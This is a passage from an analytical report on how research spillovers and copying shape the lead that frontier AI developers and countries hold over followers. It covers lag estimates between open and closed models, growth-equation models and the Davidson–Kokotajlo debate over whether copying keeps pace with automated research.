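The gaps between developers don't reveal how much they learn from each other either. Suppose a leader is 10 times as efficient as a follower that did no research of its own. If they started level and the leader improved 100-fold, the follower must have received half of the leader's progress, counted in orders of magnitude. If the leader was already 10 times ahead and both improved 100-fold, the follower must have received all of it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the gap changed over time, but the regression gives each developer a single fixed effect because the data contain too few models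 per company to let it vary.

The 7.5-fold figure is also fragile. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2 for the 122 models from major developers, 1.7 for the smaller half of those models and about 50 for the larger half. The middle period has the same effect as the last one, so the regression shows no shared progress after about June 2024. The sample excludes reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, so it misses much of the progress since late 2024. The compute figures for many large proprietary models are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues get similar results without them.

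### How far behind are the followers?

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. They usually measure how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open models do now.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have hacking skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI tracks the lag on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and on more specialised tests. The newest figure, from October 2026, covers cyber skills and is based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

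| Published | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
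| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

For Chinese and American models, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

It is hard to see a trend in these numbers. AISI's estimate of the lag is shrinking and Epoch AI's general estimate has grown by a month, but they use different tests. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

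The lags are imprecise partly because developers release models at intervals. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 from eight months earlier and GPT-5.1 from five months earlier, so its lag could be either eight months or five. These intervals may also explain why Epoch AI reports a lag of four months but an average gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months.

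*How far behind are open models?* describes another problem, a winner's curse that makes the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones.

Nearly all of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. This gap is the same as the clock-time lead, and nobody can observe it until the follower gets there. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That was the forward-looking gap when o1-preview came out in September 2024 and the backward-looking gap when R1 came out in January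 2025. If the lag is changing, a backward-looking figure published today gives the clock-time lead of several months ago.

### Why a lag doesn't reveal a spillover

A steady six-month lag could mean that two equal rivals learn nothing from each other and one started six months later (a spillover share of zero). It could also mean that the follower does no research and copies everything after six months (a share of 100%).

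Many cases in between fit as well. Suppose that only the follower learns, and both developers' software grows at a steady rate, doubling every $D$ months. With the delayed share from the section on diffusion lags, the ratio lead settles where

$$\frac{1}{q} = k^{-\lambda} q^{-p} + \sigma \times 2^{-\tau/D}$$

The left side is the follower's software level as a fraction of the leader's. The first term on the right is the part that the follower's own research supports, and the second is the part that comes from the leader.

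If software doubles every six months, a six-month lead means $q = 2$ and the left side is 0.5. If people do the research, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's own research accounts for 0.18. The remaining 0.32 has to come from the leader, through either a spillover share of 32% that arrives at once or a larger share that arrives later.

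| How the six-month lead comes about | Spillover share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and constant compute, follower started six months later | 0% | None |
| Follower has a tenth of the compute | 32% | None |
| Follower has a tenth of the compute | 46% | 3 months |
| Follower has a tenth of the compute | 64% | 6 months |
| Follower does no research | 100% | 6 months |

This is why Gan needed a second number, the catch-up time after a halt, to calculate his copying rate.

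Data on each developer's compute helps narrow down how much rivals learn from each other. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, which makes the GLM models), combined. If compute triples every year and neither developer learns from the other, one with a tenth of the compute ends up about two years behind. But GLM models trail by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

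So either Z.ai learns a good deal from the leaders, or the gap in research compute is much smaller than the gap in spending. Some of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so the research gap could be smaller. But to explain a lag of 4 to 7 months without any spillovers, Anthropic's research compute would have to be only 1.4 to 1.9 times Z.ai's. Z.ai might also be unusually efficient. Still, this comparison is better evidence of large spillovers than the lag alone. We can't tell from it how the spillovers happen, or whether a large share spills over late or a smaller share spills over quickly.

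A developer's models can also lag when its software does not. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. By Epoch AI's estimates, it used about one-eleventh as much training compute. Software progress of threefold a year would explain a factor of only 1.7 over that time. Moonshot's software, measured by the compute needed for a given score, may therefore have been ahead of the software used for GPT-5.

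Other explanations are possible. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, Moonshot may have trained its model on the outputs of stronger ones, and that model may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The comparison is also with a model that OpenAI had released months earlier, and OpenAI's software would have improved since. Still, a capability lag of a few months doesn't show whether the ratio lead $q$ is above 1.

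Better evidence would come from a change that affects one developer but not the other, such as a sudden change in the follower's supply of chips, or a halt in the leader's research, which would slow the follower only if it copies the leader. But a single developer's releases vary too much for small changes to show up. In Mertens and colleagues' data, even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

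### Discoveries that only pay at scale

Experiments also give an idea of how much less a follower with few chips gains from a discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They switched off well-known improvements one at a time in small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Everything they tested gave a combined efficiency gain of 7.9 times over the pre-2017 design, and adding improvements from other studies left the total below 100.

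In experiments with models of different sizes, replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, helped more as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The smaller improvements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

A second change came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this made almost no difference at the sizes used to derive the old scaling rule, but the benefit grew beyond them.

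Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to about $10^{22}$ operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, algorithms had by then improved efficiency 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. At $10^{16}$ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small budgets.

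As a rough calculation, if the gain rises smoothly between those two points, a developer with a tenth of the larger developer's compute gets a gain of about 1,450-fold, and one with a hundredth gets about 630-fold. In orders of magnitude, these are 90% and 79% of the larger developer's gain. A spillover share that would be 50% between developers with equal compute therefore falls to about 45% when one has ten times the other's compute. If the gain is measured in absolute units of software, as in the equations with a critical share, the developer with a tenth of the compute gets only 43% of the larger developer's gain, and the 50% share falls to about 22%.

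Individual discoveries differ widely from the average. A technique that only works above some scale is useless to a smaller follower until its own compute reaches that scale. If compute triples every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to reach the leader's current level. Neither better security nor open publication would change this delay. Techniques like this also look unpromising in small experiments, so leaders may be the only ones who can find them.

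The extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude, from models with at most 29 million parameters to the much larger ones of 2023. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning could narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out everything after 2023 and training data, which may be an important source of progress.

Scale-dependent discoveries also complicate the decomposition by Mertens and colleagues. An algorithm that makes extra compute more valuable can show up in their regression as an effect of compute, so some of the frontier progress they attribute to compute may be partly due to algorithms. They found no significant change in the benefit of extra compute over the two and a half years they studied, which suggests that this misattribution was small in that period. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

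### Catching up and staying behind

Even if developers shared every discovery, some would still have better models than others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone, including the leader, reach a higher level with the same budget. Developers with small budgets therefore keep gaining capabilities that only those with large budgets used to have, while developers with large budgets gain new ones.

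For example, suppose one developer spends ten times as much on training as another, and both budgets are fixed. The price of computing halves every two years and the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, the rates that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips and image recognition. The cost of a given result then falls about 3.6-fold a year, and the smaller developer reaches each level 22 months after the larger one, even though both get every improvement immediately. The spillover share is 100% and the delay is zero, so in the equations $q$ would be 1 and the whole lead would come from compute.

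In practice, leaders keep part of their progress to themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips and get them earlier and more cheaply than their customers do.

The lead can also shrink because performance on a task, like software itself, may have a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a frontier developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed but who benefits from shared progress in chips and algorithms. It shows that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but closes on a measure without one only if that measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

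The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose the follower fails at 1% of the steps in a task and the leader at 0.1%. On ten-step tasks, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. The follower succeeds half the time on tasks of about 70 steps, and the leader on tasks of about 700. If their error rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.001%, the gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1, but the tasks the leader completes half the time are now 100 times as long as the follower's, up from 10 times.

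Open models that score 99% on a test of routine coding may be good enough for most users and still be far behind on projects that take weeks. A government worried about a rival probably cares more about the long projects. Gaps can also widen for years before they close, even on a measure with an upper limit.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found that developers' ratings, which are based on users' votes, converged. The gaps narrowed, as described earlier, and the number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader grew 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026. This is consistent with the steady lag of open models on Epoch AI's index. The ratings compare answers that ordinary users can judge, and users may no longer notice the difference between two strong answers. Many developers can also move closer to the leader without the best open model doing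 so.

The leaderboard data contain a small hint that spillovers are incomplete. The paper predicts each developer's performance in each category from the developer's overall strength and the category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Such lasting strengths and weaknesses would be harder to explain if every technique spread quickly to everyone, but different priorities could also produce them, and random variation would account for some.

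### Where the measurements fall

The table places the evidence in the regimes from earlier sections. In every row except the second, compute is equal and both developers learn from each other in the absolute version. Software initially improves threefold a year, the estimate for pretraining. The last three rows also use the observed lag of 4 to 7 months as the diffusion delay, although the lag doesn't show what the delay is. The results column gives the spillover share that each case would need, because no one has measured the share itself. These thresholds don't apply to the percentage version.

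| Regime | Measured or estimated | Assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI share the research | $p \approx 0.76$, a rough estimate | Equal compute | A small lead closes at any share |
| People do the research, follower has a tenth of the compute | Tenfold gap in spending on compute | $\lambda = 0.6$, $p = 0.5$, software doubles every six months, delay of 4 to 7 months, only the follower learns | A six-month lead holds steady at a share of about 50% to 70% |
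| AI does the research, experiments need compute | Lag of 4 to 7 months | $p = 1.05$, delay equals lag | A small lead closes if the share is above 4% to 5% |
| AI does the research, AI labour can replace compute | Lag of 4 to 7 months | $p = 1.35$, delay equals lag | A small lead closes if the share is above 24% to 32% |
| AI does the research, returns of 2 with $\lambda = 1$ | Lag of 4 to 7 months | $p = 1.5$, delay equals lag | A small lead closes if the share is above 33% to 46% |

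## Would spillovers keep pace with faster research?

The thresholds in the last table are based on a spillover share and diffusion lag that stay constant while research speeds up. But developers influence both by deciding what to publish, sell and protect, and AI that can do research can presumably also help with copying. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagree about the net effect. As before, results without a named source are this report's own calculations.

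### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up with almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

His main argument is that accelerating growth would keep raising the larger country's share of world output. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate rises. The larger country is further along this path, so it grows faster.

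Davidson illustrates this with a curve that follows $dY/dt = cY^2$, where $Y$ is output and $c$ is a constant. This is the basic equation with $p = 2$ and output in place of software. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single economy, has 40%. When the country's output has grown about 200-fold, the rest of the world's has only tripled, and the country produces 99% of the total.

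The country needs more than half of world output for this to work, because the other countries can trade with each other and grow like one large economy. The United States has about 25%. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies are already above half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a leader growing very fast might accept a temporary loss.

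Davidson finds the objection that rivals copy fairly convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks a single AI project could improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), he asks why the leading country isn't already far ahead of the runner-up and pulling away, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, he argues, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Where regions had little contact, as with Europe and the Americas before Columbus, one did end up far ahead of the other.

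Yudkowsky explains the absence of runaway leads by a large $\sigma$ rather than a $p$ below 1. The growth figures fit either explanation, and poorer countries also grow quickly when they build factories and roads they lacked. But if he is right, the history of nations offers little reassurance to a developer chasing a rival that leaks much less than a country does.

### Why Davidson expects copying to continue

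Davidson expects knowledge to spread partly because companies want to sell their products. A company that sells access to its AI lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Companies also give away information in their announcements. When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on answering. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

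He also expects most production to happen abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by working with them. For example, it might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots could then build the next generation there.

The American government could forbid such sales, but that would cost its AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Each company gains by selling even if the country's share of world output falls, so Davidson thinks blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in a coup, but thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is less certain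 about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

### Does copying run at human speed?

Kokotajlo disagreed, partly because he expected, as he had in 2019, that leaks and spying would speed up far less than research. Britain is an awkward case for this view, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints of its early industrial technology despite laws meant to keep that technology at home. Kokotajlo answered that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that industrial spies had decades to work, whereas an AI company would need to hoard its ideas for only a few years or months.

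In his reply to Davidson, he argued that engineers in a rival country would need about as long as they do today to take apart a new product, understand it and build their own. If the leader is progressing 100 times as fast, their version is obsolete before they finish it. He also expected leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, because there would be no employees who knew the secrets for a rival to bribe or hire, and the more advanced developer would be harder to hack.

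Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion compared with sales and publications. He mainly argued that AI speeds up copying as well as discovery. Someone who copies starts with clues, such as a product or a published result, and then does the same kind of design work as the inventor. If AI makes designing from scratch 100 times as fast, he saw no reason why designing from clues should speed up less.

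Kokotajlo turned out to be thinking of followers without comparable AI, and Davidson of a world where both sides have it. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if the other countries had equally good AI. So how much copying speeds up depends on how good the follower's AI is at the time.

Kokotajlo used *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in 2025, as a rough guide. In it, when AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 100 times as fast, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI at the level of the best human researchers. Davidson conceded that copying could be too slow at that pace. He estimated that six months of such progress is like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. But he expected the follower to get nearly equal AI once software progress ran out, so it could still catch up if building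 up robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the industrial buildup to overlap with the software progress, so that the leader would have most of the useful industrial capacity by the time software progress ran out.

### What each side has to assume

If a share $\sigma$ of each discovery spills over after a delay $\tau$, the effective share is about $\sigma \times 2^{-\tau/D}$, where $D$ is the doubling time of discoveries. Faster research shortens $D$. If $\tau$ shrinks in proportion, the effective share stays the same, as Davidson's argument requires. If $\tau$ stays the same, the effective share falls toward zero as $D$ shrinks.

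Suppose the share is 50%, the lag is six months and discoveries double every six months, so the effective share is 25%. Research then becomes eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate for full automation. The table shows what happens to one developer's small lead over another when they have equal compute and learn from each other.

| What happens to the lag | New lag | Effective share | Small lead, $p = 1.5$ | Small lead, $p = 1.05$ |
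|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change | 6 months | 0.2% | Grows | Grows |
| One month of it is fixed, the rest shrinks eightfold | 1.6 months | 11% | Grows | Closes |
| All of it shrinks eightfold | 0.75 months | 25% | Closes | Closes |

So a lead can grow even if AI speeds up most of the work of copying. At $p = 1.5$, a one-month delay that AI can't shorten is enough to make the lead grow. The delay could be the time needed to train a model or the wait until the leader releases a product that rivals can study. With the weaker feedback in the last column, the lead closes if the lag falls below about 3.3 months.

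In a model where copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month, Davidson has to assume that $\delta$ rises as fast as the growth rate of software, while Kokotajlo has to assume that it rises much less. Gan keeps $\delta$ constant as research accelerates, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

The exchange also suggests that the lag should depend on the gap between the developers. Suppose that at human speed, copying a discovery takes six months and the leader's discoveries double every six months. The leader's AI now works 100 times as fast as people and the follower's 10 times as fast. The follower then needs 18 days to copy a discovery, while the leader's discoveries double every 1.8 days. The follower is therefore copying discoveries that are ten doublings out of date, which add about 0.1% as much as the leader's current ones. If both had equally fast AI, the copied discoveries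 would be only one doubling out of date.

Copying would then work roughly as Davidson expects when rivals are close and as Kokotajlo expects when they are far apart. This resembles the logistic version of Benhabib and Spiegel's model, where a follower that is too far behind never recovers, so a small lead could close while a slightly larger one became permanent.

### Doing research with the leader's AI

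A follower might not need to copy anything if it can use the leader's AI. The economist Parker Whitfill gives an example in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid for the research behind GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The equations partly support this. A follower that rents the leader's newest model gets as much research out of each chip as the leader does, while the difficulty of its next improvement still depends on its own level:

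$$\frac{dS_F}{dt} = (C_F \times S_L)^{\lambda} \times S_F^{\,1-\beta}$$

The leader's growth rate divided by the follower's is then $k^{\lambda} q^{-\beta}$, the same as when people do the research. The lead settles at $k^r$, so with equal compute it disappears, however high the returns are. With twice the compute and $r = 2$, the leader ends up 4 times ahead, whereas without this access its lead would grow without limit. The follower doesn't need to learn any of the leader's secrets for this to happen. Unlike the competitor in Whitfill's example, it doesn't overtake a leader with the same compute, because in this equation it still has to make each improvement itself.

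All of this depends on the leader making its best model available. If the model it sells is worse than the one it uses internally by a factor $u$, then for $r$ above 1 the lead settles at $(k \times u)^r$. Selling a model half as good as its internal one therefore helps the leader as much as doubling its chips. With equal compute and $r = 1.2$, a three-month release delay gives a lead of 2.3 if software doubles every three months ($u = 2$) and 12 if it doubles every month ($u = 8$).

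A leader could restrict access by keeping its best models for itself, selling only weaker or narrower ones, or limiting how much customers can use them. Usage limits would hinder followers because AI research would need a lot of computing. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models, which stops competitors from training on it, and has accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. A follower that stole the leader's model parameters could get around all of these restrictions.

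### How much can a leader withhold?

Paul Christiano argued in reply to Kokotajlo's 2019 post that a project that hoards its technology falls behind in compute, because a project that sells its technology can spend the income on more research. Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments could cover the loss for a few years. Another reader doubted this, because in an economy growing that fast, an investor who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. A company might earn income and still keep its methods secret by selling AI services, as Google does with search.

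The two-developer model gives an idea of how much secrecy helps the leader. With $p = 0.5$ and a leader that does research twice as fast as the follower would at the same level, the lead settles at 1.7 if the spillover share is 25% and at 4 if nothing spills over. With $\lambda = 0.6$, complete secrecy gives a larger lead than a 25% spillover share as long as the leader keeps at least half of the compute it would otherwise have, even if the follower becomes equally secretive.

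AI companies might not be able to keep their secrets even if they tried. *Lock Down the Labs*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, claims that a spy could learn a company's algorithmic secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through the office windows. Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to reach the Chinese government within one to two years. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo says that security experts at the major AI companies told him spies had probably already penetrated the companies.

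This weakens the case for hoarding while people still do the research. A company that improved its security only when AI took over the research would keep its later discoveries to itself, but the follower would start with many of the earlier ones.

### Spillovers and research budgets

Spillovers also affect how much research developers do. In *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, Spence (1984) studied firms whose research lowers their own costs and partly benefits their rivals. Spillovers weaken each firm's reason to invest because its rivals share the gains. They also make a given cost reduction cheaper for the industry because each firm can use the others' research.

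D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas show both effects. The table applies them to one illustrative market. Research by competing firms that share nothing is set to 100.

| Spillover share | Research per firm, separate budgets | Cost reduction per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| 25% | 90 | 112 | 59 |
| 50% | 78 | 117 | 78 |
| 75% | 64 | 112 | 103 |
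| 100% | 50 | 100 | 140 |

Competing firms that share all their research do half as much of it as firms that share none, and end up with the same costs. When more than half of each firm's research spills over, firms do more research if they set their budgets jointly than if they set them separately. This is because, in this model, a cut in a firm's own costs raises its sales by twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's costs lowers them, so above that level of spillover the rival's research helps the firm.

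If AI developers behaved this way, the gains from sharing would be smaller than the growth equations imply. In the market above, two equal firms with a 40% share would each cut their research by 17%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, sharing would then make two AI developers 1.25 times as fast, instead of 1.4 times. The ratio lead wouldn't change, because both would cut their research by the same percentage.

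One-way learning would also change the lead. Suppose only one firm's discoveries leak, in the same market. If 10% leak, that firm does about a quarter less research than its rival. If 50% leak, it does only a third as much. If research costs five times as much, the firm in the 50% case does about a third less than its rival. For an AI leader, this would lower $k$, so it would lose some of its advantage in compute as well as some of its discoveries.

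These firms care only about profit from a single product market. A government that feared a rival's military lead, or a company that expected the first advanced AI to be worth far more than the second, might respond to leaks by spending more. The response also depends on the kind of rival. Using a 1994 survey of American industrial research, Ceccagnoli found that imitation by rivals that do their own research discourages a firm's research, but less so when more of its rivals do no research.

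The spillover share could also be explained within the model instead of fixed in advance. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested this in an erratum, and Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders (2003) took up the idea in *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates*. The erratum suggests that basic research leaks more than applied development, that standardised products are easier to copy, and that firms in a joint research agreement share more with each other than with outsiders. By the first suggestion, the share between AI developers would fall if progress came less from general methods and more from engineering specific to one company's systems, even if copying became as fast as discovery.
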